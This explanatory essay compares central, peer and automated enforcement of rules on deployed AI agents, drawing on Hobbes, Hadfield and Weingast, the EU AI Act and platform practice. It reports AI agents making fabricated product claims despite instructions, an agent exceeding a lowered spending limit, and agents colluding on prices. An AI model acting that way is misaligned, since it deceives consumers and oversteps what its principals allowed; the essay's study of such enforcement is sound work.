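# Who enforces rules on deployed AI agents: a central authority, peers or automated systems

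## What it takes to enforce a rule on an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Businesses use agents to handle customer queries, process refunds, recommend products and manage marketing campaigns, all examples from *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's consumer and competition regulator. Cardholders in Australia can also authorise an agent to complete a purchase through a service Mastercard launched there in January 2026, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government.

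When agents from different firms share a market or a platform, some will break its rules. Enforcement means detecting a possible breach, deciding whether it is one, and preventing or penalising it. People disagree about who should do this. Some would give a central body the sole power to punish, some would leave policing to the other participants, and others would have software block or penalise a breach with no human decision in the case. The disagreement is hard to follow without treating the jobs involved in enforcement separately.

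### The agent and who stands behind it

Most of these agents run on a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of the Gradient Institute's work by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that, unlike other uses of LLMs, agents take account of the results of their past actions. Reid and colleagues describe the process as a loop. The model plans a step. The software around the model, known as the harness, turns that plan into an action, such as sending a message or placing an order, and returns the outcome to the model, which plans again. This loop lets an agent try a second route when the first one fails. It also means that nobody can list in advance everything a broadly capable agent might do, so approval before deployment cannot settle whether the agent will keep to the rules.

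The developer makes the model. The deployer puts the agent to work, and the principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. A firm that runs an agent for itself is both deployer and principal, while a traveller who asks a booking company's agent to find a flight is only a principal. The developer is often a separate company, and specialist suppliers now sell agents to firms that lack the expertise to build them. In Britain, if an agent breaks consumer law, the CMA holds the business that uses it responsible. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that this applies even if someone else designed or provided the agent.

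Suppose a firm that sells water filters runs a marketing agent on a social media platform, where rival firms' agents compete for the same users. The platform forbids deceptive product claims. The agent falsely claims in a post that an independent laboratory has certified the filter.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated a platform much like this one. Each agent marketed a product, and its reward was the number of votes it received from 64 simulated users, who voted for the posts they preferred. The researchers adapted the rules from Meta's advertising policies and let agents report one another to the platform. The breaches included fabricated product claims. Some of the offending agents had been explicitly told to follow the rules, but the researchers had previously trained them on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to marketing. An agent may therefore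 make a false claim about a water filter even if no one at the firm asked for it.

### The jobs inside enforcement

A rule against deceptive claims does nothing to the post by itself. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, set out what has to happen, using a model from Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*. A detector watches for actions that a rule covers. An evaluator works out whether the action breaks the rule and which sanction, if any, fits. To do so it consults the rules and sanctions in force, and also the history of earlier sanctions and what came of them. An executor applies the sanction. Afterwards a controller checks whether the sanction had any effect, and a legislator revises the rules in the light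 of that experience. (The model counts rewards for compliance as sanctions too. In the narrower and more usual sense, a sanction is a cost that someone imposes for a breach.)

Different parties can fill these roles. Yan and colleagues give a toy program with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If Alice misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, the program issues a fine, which Bob has two seconds to collect. If Bob fails, the program removes Bob from the system. In this example, the program issues the fine, one agent collects it from another, and the collecting agent is also subject to a rule.

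*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives violators a way back into good standing, which none of the five roles specifically covers. An agent's status escalates from active to warned, fined and suspended, but it can recover from each penalty. Warnings and suspensions lapse with time, while a fined agent returns to active status through a clean record or credits that it earns. The scheme is a governance graph, a public, machine-readable list of the states an agent can be in and what moves it between them. Without the return paths, a violator does better to conceal its breaches than to stop committing them.

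For the water-filter post, the jobs might fall out as follows.

| Job | Who could hold it |
|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The platform, in its advertising policy; a legislature, in consumer law |
| Detecting a possible breach | Rival agents that see the post; the platform's monitoring software; a customer who complains |
| Deciding whether it is a breach | The platform's staff; an AI model that classifies posts; a regulator or court |
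| Preventing or penalising it | A filter that stops the post; the platform, which suspends the agent; a regulator, which fines the firm |
| Restoring good standing | The platform, after an appeal or a correction; a timer that ends the suspension |

The question "Who enforces the rule?" can therefore have several true answers at once. The formal division of jobs also does not always match the real one. In the simplest mechanism that Ye and Steinhardt tested, the platform immediately removes any agent named in a report, and a removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. The platform formally imposes the sanction, but the rival that files the report in effect decides it, because nobody looks at the post between the report and the removal.

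### Preventing a breach or penalising it

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), a paper on systems of many interacting agents, distinguishes regimentation, which makes breaking a rule impossible, from sanctioning, which only discourages it. To regiment a rule on product claims, a platform might hold back every post that mentions a certification until the agent supplies the certificate. If it relied on sanctions instead, it would let the post appear and suspend the agent afterwards if the claim broke the rule.

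Regimentation keeps customers from ever seeing the false claim, but it has two drawbacks, according to *Governing Governance* (2017), a doctoral dissertation. Somebody must be able to build the barrier, and the barrier stops people from breaking the rule even when breaking it is right, as when a driver speeds in an emergency. Sanctions allow for such exceptions, but they need a further measure for people who don't comply. For example, a passenger without a train ticket owes a fine, and a passenger who refuses to pay it has to leave the train.

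How well a barrier can enforce a rule depends a good deal on the rule. Software can check a purchase against a spending limit because the transaction contains all the necessary information. It cannot tell from a post whether a laboratory really tested a water filter, and if it requires a certificate, it can still accept a forged one. Even a spending limit works only if the check happens at the right moment. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. During a negotiation lasting several days, the buyer notices that the figure should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer cannot undo the purchase alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process, where someone must decide what to do about a breach that the software was supposed to prevent.

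### Sanctions on the agent and sanctions on the firm

A penalty for the water-filter post can fall on the agent or on the firm that runs it. The platform can suspend the agent, remove it, or cancel the credentials that other systems use to recognise it. A regulator can fine the firm without acting against the agent. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaches of consumer law, and the law firm Ashurst points out in *Free agent?* that misleading practices count as breaches whether they come from people or from AI agents.

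Reid and colleagues write that dismissal and liability deter employees but do not apply to agents, and that an AI is "not sanctionable". This claim is too broad, because suspending an agent stops its posts whatever happens inside the model, and that may be what matters most to the platform's users. Whether the prospect of suspension changes how an agent behaves is a separate, empirical question.

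A more mundane difficulty is working out what exactly to suspend. A firm can run many copies of an agent from a single specification, and a flaw in the specification is then present in every copy. Suspending one account leaves the others running, and the firm can open a new account the next day. A fine penalizes the firm itself, which can rewrite the specification or switch supplier. But a regulator has to know whose agent it was, and its case is likely to take far longer than a suspension. A platform can suspend the agent today without preventing the regulator from fining the firm next year.

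### Central, peer and automated enforcement

Central enforcement means that only one body may decide on sanctions and impose them. Peer enforcement means that other participants report the violator, refuse to deal with it or penalise it themselves. Automated enforcement means that software applies a rule and its consequence without a human deciding the case.

The older research on multi-agent systems divides the field a little differently. Yan and colleagues list three approaches: an institutional one, with a single authority; a social one, in which some agents can enforce rules against others; and self-enforcement, in which agents hold themselves to the rules. For an LLM agent, self-enforcement depends on how the developer trained the model and what the deployer told it to do. That surely prevents many breaches, but it leaves nobody to respond when it fails, as it did with the simulated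 marketing agents that broke the rules despite instructions to obey them.

Their list of approaches rightly omits automation, because "central" and "peer" describe who holds the power to enforce, whereas "automated" describes how someone exercises it. The categories therefore overlap. If a platform owns the suspension software and lets nobody else suspend, its enforcement is both central and automated. If a rival firm takes the water-filter claim to court, a peer has detected the breach and a central body decides the case.

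Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built a system that mixes central and automated enforcement in a simulated market where firms might collude. A separate piece of software does each job. The Oracle turns public market data into cases with evidence, and a policy program selects a response. A Controller then carries out the response if the published governance graph lists that step, and records it in a log that nobody can rewrite. No person decides individual cases, but people wrote the graph, which defines every consequence the software can impose. Who may change the graph and who can reverse a mistaken suspension matter more than whether the scheme is called central or automated.

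### Who is in a position to enforce

Some enforcers are available only in some deployments. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. An example is a company whose help-desk agents pass tickets to one another. The company writes the rules, controls the systems the agents run on, and can halt any agent, so it can do every job in the table above. If a customer sends an agent to talk to a customer-service system designed for humans, the system is no longer under singular governance because it now includes an agent the company doesn't govern, and the company may not notice.

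Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The participants may write the rules together, or a single operator may set them, as a marketplace does. The water-filter firm and its rivals are in this position. Each deployer can inspect and stop its own agents, but it cannot inspect anyone else's. The shared framework has to provide the enforcement that deployers cannot. Part of this comes from an agreement that binds the organisations, such as standards of conduct or a procedure for disputes, and part from infrastructure that acts on the agents directly, such as a common identity system.

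All three kinds of enforcement can operate at once. Reid and colleagues imagine a marketplace where sellers' agents drift into raising prices together, against its rules. Monitoring the agents' written reasoning may reveal the pattern, in which case the sellers must tell the marketplace and withdraw their agents. If that monitoring misses it, the marketplace can look for matching price rises across all sellers and respond with an automatic suspension.

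Open environments have no common governor. Agents meet unknown counterparties over public infrastructure, and no party has the standing to issue identities to all of them or to shut one down everywhere. An agent that cheats one counterparty can use a different identity with the next. One party can also create many false identities to gain influence or escape a bad reputation, a tactic known as a Sybil attack. Identities appear to be easy to create. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or close to 90 agents for each. Enforcement therefore depends on each deployer's control over its own agent, including the choice to refuse dealings with strangers, and on whatever identity and reputation systems the participants adopt voluntarily. Reid and colleagues consider those systems largely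 immature.

The three settings describe the rules that deployers share, and the law applies in all of them. If the water-filter agent posted its claim on dozens of sites with no common operator, no platform could suspend it everywhere. Rivals could warn others about the agent, but it could avoid the warning by changing its name. The CMA could still fine the firm if someone traced the posts to it.

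## The case for a central authority

Agents in open environments have no common governor. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people in that position end up at war. People are roughly equal in strength, he reasoned, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who feel threatened. Nobody is safe, so everyone relies on their own strength and watches everyone else.

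In the chapter *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes rejects several less drastic ways to keep people secure. Promises alone do not help, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". A small alliance fails because a few extra fighters on the other side can beat it. A large crowd does no better if its members follow their own judgment, since they disagree about how to use their strength and get in each other's way. People who unite for a single war fall out when it ends. Hobbes concludes that the only solution is for everyone to permanently hand their power to one man or one assembly, on condition that everybody else does the same.

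In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes says this sovereign's powers must include making the rules of property, deciding every dispute about law or fact, commanding the army and punishing offenders. He insists that these powers can't be divided. A sovereign who gives away the army gains nothing by keeping the courts, because nobody will carry out their judgments. Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on the belief that king, Lords and Commons could share these powers.

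In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defines a state as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Weber notes that kin groups and many other bodies once used force as a matter of course, but may now do so only as far as the state permits. This definition describes modern states without recommending them. It also allows others to use force, as when a security guard lawfully ejects a shoplifter, but only the state can give them permission. Central enforcement is stricter than Weber's arrangement because it gives nobody else that permission.

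### Testing the reasons on AI agents

Advocates of a central enforcer usually give five reasons for having one: it ends feuds, makes final decisions, treats like cases alike, can overpower the strongest violator and can itself be held to account. Some of these benefits require a monopoly on enforcement, while others require only a competent public enforcer.

Peer enforcement can lead to feuds. Hobbes argued that bees and ants live together without a ruler partly because each one's own good is the same as the group's, and because they lack the skill with words that lets people make evil look good. Agents that all work for one company are somewhat like the bees, at least in sharing a purpose. But rival firms' marketing agents compete for the same users, and their job is to write persuasively. If one reports another, the second can report it back.

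Hobbes assumed a rough equality in which even the weak can threaten the strong. This held in Ye and Steinhardt's simplest mechanism, but only because the platform acted on every report without checking it. Ending a feud between agents that report each other requires someone who can check the reports and punish false ones, but rivals can keep the right to refuse to deal with each other. The stakes are also lower than in Hobbes's account, since a firm can restore a deleted agent from a copy.

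The argument that disputes need final answers does require a single authority, but only for the final decision. If a platform suspends the water-filter agent and a court orders it reinstated, the dispute ends as long as everyone accepts that the court ranks above the platform. Two bodies of equal rank could continue the dispute indefinitely. On a question of fact, such as whether a laboratory certified the filter, customers can't rely on conflicting answers. Platforms can still have different house rules, because nobody needs to decide which rules are right.

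Equal treatment has more to do with Weber's picture of the official than with Hobbes. Under what Weber calls legal authority, people obey because they accept the rules as valid, and the official applies those rules "without scorn and bias". Copies of an agent make this unusually easy to test, because if two copies publish the same false claim, the enforcer has no excuse for suspending only one. A single enforcer makes consistency easier but doesn't guarantee it, and several enforcers can be nearly as consistent if they share a rulebook and a court of appeal.

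To overpower the strongest violators, which are likely to be large developers, an authority needs the engineers, computing power and access to examine their models. These are scarce, so spreading them over many small agencies may leave none able to examine the models. This is a good reason to concentrate expertise, but a weaker reason to forbid anyone else to enforce the rules, because a rival's lawsuit does not use up the authority's engineers.

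Hobbes would have rejected the fifth reason, because in his account every subject is the author of whatever the sovereign does, so no subject can accuse or punish the sovereign. The idea of an accountable enforcer comes from a different tradition, that of government by settled laws known in advance, which *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) traces from Aristotle through Locke to Hayek. A single enforcer gives the public one body to blame, but someone outside that body has to be able to overrule it, which means it can't hold all the power.

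Even the case for having some public enforcer has a gap. Hadfield and Weingast complain that much social science treats law as the product of a government that already has an effective monopoly of force, which is little help to anyone trying to create order where no such government exists. They think legal order can arise without one. Their complaint also applies to AI agents dealing across borders on public infrastructure, where there is not yet a central authority for deployers to obey.

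### What the European Union has centralised

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a central authority over AI, but its enforcement is only partly central. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid system in which the member states and the European Commission share enforcement.

The Commission's clearest monopoly is over general-purpose AI models, which developers and their customers build into many products, including agents. Article 88 of the Act gives it exclusive power to enforce model providers' duties and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. These duties include, for providers of the most powerful models, assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Providers have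 until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the provider has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. Under Article 92, it may appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

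The Act justifies this monopoly on grounds of capacity, which have little to do with feuds or final answers. Recital 162 refers to making the best use of centralised expertise and synergies at Union level.

An agent is more than a model, however, and the rules for finished AI systems divide enforcement differently. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, widened the AI Office's exclusive competence over systems. In the Future of Life Institute's published text, the amended Article 75 divides enforcement roughly as follows.

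| Whose compliance is in question | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A company that provides a general-purpose model | The Commission alone, through the AI Office |
| A company that provides an agent built on its own model, or on one from the same corporate group | The AI Office alone, with exceptions |
| A company that provides an AI system built into a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office alone |
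| A company that provides any other agent built on an outside developer's model | A national authority |
| A firm that deploys an agent from an unrelated provider | A national authority |

The exceptions in the second row include product-safety law, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and some systems from police forces, border authorities and banks. According to Recital 31 of the Omnibus, on EUR-Lex, national authorities should keep responsibility where sector-specific supervision exists.

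Three companies behind one agent can answer to different authorities. Suppose the water-filter firm bought its marketing agent from a specialist supplier, which built it on another company's model. The model developer would answer to the Commission, while the supplier and the water-filter firm would answer to national authorities. If the firm had instead bought the agent directly from the model developer, the developer would answer to the AI Office for both the model and the agent, and the firm would still answer to its national authority.

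The European Commission alone decides on sanctions against model providers, but others can report suspected problems. A national authority with good grounds to suspect a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises can send a reasoned request, and the AI Office has four months to announce whether it will act. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider through a channel that the Commission described in July 2026. A panel of independent scientists can raise an alert about a model, and the AI Office must answer the alert within two weeks.

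AI Office staff may enter a company's premises, examine its records and seal its offices, but they have no police of their own. If the company resists, the national authority has to help them, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. Hobbes would have found this arrangement especially odd, because the Commission judges companies while the member states control the use of force, and he claimed that nobody can divide these powers. EU competition law has worked in much the same way for decades, and companies do pay the fines, which counts against his claim.

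For now, the AI Office has fewer rules to apply to agents than the table suggests. The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. The reasons included missing technical standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and concern about uneven application across member states, a problem that a single enforcer is supposed to solve.

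### Overlapping enforcers in the United States

No one has a comparable monopoly under American law. If the water-filter firm sells across the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against the false certification as a deceptive practice, and so can state attorneys general under their own consumer-protection laws. A competitor can sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, and customers can often sue under state law. They generally don't have to wait for one another.

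Because of this overlap, if a federal agency lacks the staff or the will to pursue a case, an attorney general or a rival may take it up. But the firm may have to defend the same post several times, and the courts may disagree. The EU has a milder version of this problem where its digital laws overlap. Under the Omnibus recitals, authorities should take earlier fines for the same conduct into account so that the total stays proportionate.

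Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating a confidential draft of a federal AI bill in Congress until Politico published it in October 2026. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill then before Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). Under the draft, nobody would license the evaluators who test models, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

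The EU differs from Anthropic's draft on both the choice of evaluators and the withdrawal of models. The Commission may choose the experts who evaluate a general-purpose model. For high-risk systems under the AI Office that need an outside assessment before sale, it must use bodies designated by public authorities, and it can immediately withdraw the task from a body that performs badly. A government that doesn't license evaluators has less leverage over those who pass unsafe models. The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw a model without going to court first, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to prove its case before anything happened. The draft protects developers better against a mistaken ban, but it protects the public less well when strong evidence of danger falls short of proving that a catastrophe is imminent.

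A federal law can override state laws without creating a strong federal enforcer. State attorneys general would then lose some of their power to enforce rules on AI agents, leaving fewer enforcers without adding the capacity that justifies centralisation.

### Regulators reach companies, platforms reach agents

All these public bodies act mainly on companies, by fining a provider, inspecting its offices or ordering it to change a product. The closest they come to sanctioning an agent is an order against an AI system. The AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a system it supervises, such as a marketing agent that a developer built on its own model, without acting against the model. Such an order is still blunt because it applies to the whole product. If the water-filter firm used such an agent, a recall would stop its copy and also the copies that other firms used without breaking any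 rule.

A platform operator can be far more precise. Within its own service, it writes the rules, runs the monitoring and decides who may have an account. If it lets nobody else suspend accounts, it is a private central authority over the agents it hosts. Weber's principle that the state holds a monopoly on legitimate physical force hardly restricts the operator, because closing an account takes no force, and businesses may ordinarily refuse to deal with someone unless a contract or a law stops them.

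Suppose a rival complains about the water-filter post to Britain's CMA, which first has to decide whether to assign some of its limited staff to the case. If it goes ahead, it identifies the firm behind the account and demands records, such as the agent's instructions and any certificate from the laboratory. The firm may reply that nobody told the agent to invent a certification. It is still liable, though this may affect the penalty. The firm can respond before the final decision and appeal to a court afterwards. The CMA may fine the firm and order it to stop making the claim on every site where it advertises to British consumers.

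Within minutes of the same complaint, the platform can hide the post, suspend the agent and ask the firm for the certificate. If the firm doesn't send one, the agent stays suspended. The platform doesn't need to find out why the agent made the claim or who trained the model. But it can't compel the laboratory to answer questions, so a competent forgery may well get the agent reinstated. It also can't stop the agent from making the claim elsewhere.

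In the EU, the case would mostly fall outside the AI Act. A false claim about a water filter falls under consumer law, which national authorities largely enforce. The model's developer does not breach its duties under the Act just because one customer's agent lied in an advertisement. The Commission's new powers would matter if the lie were evidence of a problem with the model itself, such as a systemic risk the developer had failed to assess.

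The platform's interests also differ from the regulator's. It earns money from advertisers, so it may be slow to suspend a large one. It may also run agents that compete with those it polices. A public authority can be too cautious or yield to political pressure, but it does not sell advertising to the firms it investigates.

### Who restrains the central authority

Hobbes anticipated the complaint that unlimited power would leave subjects at the mercy of the ruler's passions. He replied that the worst any government is likely to do to its people is slight compared with the horrors of civil war. That comparison doesn't apply well to a market for water filters, where the alternative to a central enforcer is more fraud and more quarrels between sellers. A business could reasonably prefer some fraud and quarreling to an unchecked authority that could close it down.

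Modern defenders of central enforcement point instead to courts, appeals and elections, and the AI Act's legal checks are fairly strong. Before the Commission fines a model provider, it must present its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the Omnibus, companies that the AI Office investigates over their AI systems also have a right to see much of its file, and the office must publish its decisions on breaches, including the penalties.

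The electoral check is less direct. Voters choose the European Parliament, which elects the Commission's president and can dismiss the whole Commission, but nobody votes on how the AI Office handles a case. Parliament can also change the law. It adopted the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, which gave the AI Office more to supervise.

This reply works, but it gives up much of what Hobbes wanted. If a court can cancel the authority's fine and a parliament can rewrite its powers, no single body has full control of enforcement. The defenders are left with a public enforcer that has concentrated expertise but is subject to a court's final decision. National authorities, competitors and platforms could enforce rules alongside it.

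The objection is stronger against platforms. Advertisers do not elect the operator, and leaving does them little good if their customers stay. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to give reasons for a suspension and to run a free internal complaints system. A water-filter firm that loses there can go to an independent dispute body, but that body's decision does not bind the platform. After that, the firm has to sue, and its agent stays suspended in the meantime unless a judge orders otherwise.

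## The case for enforcement by peers

When no platform or regulator can punish a violator, the parties it deals with still can, by refusing to deal with it again. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and the political scientist Barry Weingast think that this can be enough to sustain a legal order. A legal order here is a system of public rules that people mostly follow, with an accepted way to settle what counts as a breach. In their account, ordinary participants do all the punishing, but a public institution still has to tell them what to punish.

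### One seller, two buyers and no court

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) imagine a market with one seller and two buyers. In each round, the buyers pay the seller in advance for a good. Occasionally the seller has a chance to save money by cutting corners with one buyer, who then receives something worthless. The seller keeps the payment either way, and a buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for a round.

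Suppose the good is a water filter that sells for 10 and costs 6 to make properly, so the seller earns 4 on an honest sale. Shipping a worthless filter saves the 6. If only the cheated buyer then stays away for a round, the seller loses 4 and is still 2 ahead. If the other buyer stays away too, the seller loses 8 and ends up 2 behind, which is enough to deter cheating.

More generally, let P be the price, c the cost the seller saves by cheating, and δ the value the seller puts on a unit of profit in the next round compared with one today (in the example, δ is 1). Each boycotting buyer costs the seller δ(P − c). Hadfield and Weingast assume that only a joint boycott works, which means that

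δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c).

In the example, 4 < 6 < 8, so enforcement depends on the buyer who was not cheated. That buyer has to know that the seller did something wrong and be willing to give up a purchase because of it.

It is hard for peers to know when a seller has done wrong, because buyers disagree about what counts as wrong. A delivery two days late may badly hurt a shop that keeps no stock but barely affect one with a full warehouse. Hadfield and Weingast assume that each buyer judges by a private standard that nobody else can work out with reasonable effort. It doesn't help much if the injured buyer announces that it has been wronged. The seller could not have predicted the announcement, so the threat of a boycott gave it no guidance about what to avoid. This difficulty is absent from many earlier models of reputation, in which all traders agree on what cheating is.

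The solution is an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. It could be a supreme court, the elders of a village or a merchants' guild, and it needs no power to punish anyone. If a buyer complains and the institution rules that the seller acted wrongfully, neither buyer buys from the seller in the next round.

The uninjured buyer joins the boycott to protect itself in the future. The other buyers cannot see whether it still thinks the system is worth supporting, so they judge by its actions. If it keeps buying, they conclude that it has given up on joint boycotts. The seller then has no reason to behave, and may mistreat that buyer too.

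Whether a boycott is worthwhile for the buyer depends on how often the institution agrees with the buyer about what counts as cheating. Say a working filter is worth 15 to the buyer, and a seller who faces no punishment would cheat one round in five. Buying from that seller nets the buyer only 2 a round on average, so the buyer loses 2 by boycotting. If the institution condemns half of what the buyer regards as cheating, deterrence saves the buyer 1.5 in every later round, and the buyer recovers the loss in two rounds. If the institution condemns only one case in 20, recovery takes 14 rounds, and an impatient buyer won't boycott.

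Each buyer must also expect the other to take part. If both boycott with the same probability, the seller in the example expects to lose 8 times that probability, so cheating no longer leaves the seller worse off on average once the probability drops to three quarters.

### What the classifier has to be like

Hadfield and Weingast then work out which features would keep the buyers taking part. Their list resembles those that legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller drew up to describe law, although the buyers care only about profit, not fairness.

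| Feature of the institution | What it means | What happens to the boycott without it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Everyone can see the rules and rulings | The other buyer doesn't know there is anything to punish |
| Clarity and a final arbiter | Each case has one answer, and one known body settles doubts | One buyer stays away while the other keeps buying |
| Stability | The rules do not swing from round to round | A boycott today buys no protection tomorrow |
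| Prospectivity and congruence | Rulings guide future conduct and match the announced rules | The seller cannot tell what to avoid |
| Generality | The rules extend to cases that nobody listed | Buyers cannot tell whether a new trick counts |
| Neutral, impersonal reasoning | The result does not depend on who applies the rules | Rulings become harder to predict |
| Public reasoning and an open process | The parties can present evidence and hear the reasons | The institution never learns of harms that only the buyer can see |
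| Universality | The rules protect everyone whose boycott matters | A buyer whom the rules ignore stops taking part |

The last feature guarantees less than its name suggests. If two wealthy buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the boycott works even if the institution ignores a third, poorer buyer. An AI marketplace that relied on a few large retailers to punish violators would have the same reason to neglect small retailers.

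*What is Law?*, Truth on the Market's summary of the paper, rightly calls the result an existence proof. It shows that legal order is possible without a central enforcer under these assumptions. The model starts with a trusted classifier already in place, so it doesn't show how one would come into being.

The model also distinguishes two kinds of peer enforcement. In the spontaneous kind, each participant decides for itself what is wrong and how to react. In the coordinated kind, peers punish only what a common authority has classified as a breach. Ye and Steinhardt's simplest mechanism reversed these roles, with peers judging what counted as a breach and an authority removing any agent that a rival reported.

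### Law without police

In *Law without the State*, Hadfield and Weingast (2013) use their model to reinterpret several historical cases. Medieval Iceland is probably the best of them. According to Kerekes and Williamson's *Discovering Law*, it had an elaborate legal system between 930 and 1262 but no coercive state. At the assembly each summer, an official called the Law Speaker recited a third of the law from memory and answered questions about the law. Hadfield and Weingast cite this official as an example of the final arbiter their model requires.

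Medieval Icelandic courts gave judgments but had no officers to carry them out. Victims who won a case had to enforce the judgment themselves, and those who were too weak could transfer the claim to someone stronger. Under full outlawry, the heaviest sentence, nobody was allowed to feed, shelter or transport the outlaw, and anyone could kill him without penalty. Helping an outlaw was also an offence, which gave neighbours a reason to take part in enforcing the sentence even if they had no quarrel with him. *Excommunication and outlawry in the legal world of medieval Iceland* (Walgenbach, 2024) argues that the Church's practice of excommunication shaped this punishment.

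The system lasted for more than three centuries, longer than many states. It broke down when a few families took control of most of the chieftaincies. Outlawry was little threat to a man with hundreds of armed followers, and after decades of fighting the Icelanders submitted to the king of Norway. Hobbes's worry about the strongest violator came true in Iceland, but only after a long time.

Hadfield and Weingast also point to ancient Athens, which had no public prosecutors in the modern sense. In many cases any citizen could prosecute, and a large jury decided. A private litigant who won usually had to collect the award himself. A man who lost his civic rights could not enter the marketplace or speak in the assembly, and any citizen who saw him there could have him arrested. Hadfield and Weingast describe Athens as having no specialised enforcement agency, which is slightly too strong, since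 a board known as the Eleven ran the prison and oversaw executions.

The Athenians knew that people abuse the right to accuse. In most public cases, a prosecutor who failed to win a fifth of the jury's votes had to pay 1,000 drachmas and lost the right to bring such cases again. A platform that acts on reports from rival agents could use almost the same rule.

In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) name this style of enforcement and define it as "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". They respond to the objection that international law is not really law because it has no police, arguing that a legal system can leave enforcement to outsiders, who can exclude violators instead of using force. Icelandic outlawry fits the definition only loosely, because outlaws could lawfully be killed.

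In a shorter piece for Opinio Juris, *Outcasting* (2011), Hathaway and Shapiro stress that outcasting means much more than shaming or shunning, and give the World Trade Organization (WTO) as an example. When a country loses a WTO case and does not comply, the WTO imposes no penalty of its own but authorises the winning country to withdraw trade benefits from the loser, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the harm. The WTO decides the case and leaves the punishment to its members, much as in the model.

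The WTO also shows what happens when the classifier fails. In December 2019 its appeals body was left with too few judges to hear appeals, because the United States had blocked new appointments. From then on, a country that lost a case could stall it by appealing. Other members could still impose tariffs, but they no longer had a final ruling to base them on.

Hathaway and Shapiro match the design of outcasting to the problem. If exclusion burdens those who have to carry it out, the rules can make it mandatory. If it is too attractive, as when it gives a country an excuse to keep out foreign goods, the rules can require a judgment first or limit the penalty to the size of the harm. If the victim's own refusal hurts too little, the rules can bring in third parties, like the second buyer in Hadfield and Weingast's market.

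They also concede that outcasting favours the powerful and works only on those who benefit from cooperation. After Antigua won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling, an arbitrator in 2007 allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year. That sum is trivial for the United States, and the two countries had still not settled the dispute a decade later. A small firm whose agent refuses to deal with a dominant platform's agent would be in much the same position as Antigua.

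### From a hunting camp to AI agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a legal registry of AI agents, takes one of its enforcement ideas from a band of forest hunters. In the 1950s, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived with the BaMbuti of the Ituri forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The BaMbuti had no chiefs or courts. During a hunt, a man named Cephu set his net in front of everyone else's, so the animals the band was driving ran into it first.

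The band took the meat from Cephu's huts. For several hours nobody would speak to him. A youth who was not much of a hunter refused him a chair, and the women and children laughed at him. Later that night he joined in the singing, and Turnbull wrote that he was then as much a member of the band as anyone. The silence worked because Cephu needed the others. He had talked of leaving, but his few families were too small a group to hunt well on their own.

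In the version for AI agents, an agent that observes a breach reports it. Once someone verifies the report, each counterparty reduces the violator's standing in proportion to the breach, and restores it after the violator puts things right. Even a low-ranking agent can take part, as the youth did. It can, for example, refuse a request from the agent that directs its work.

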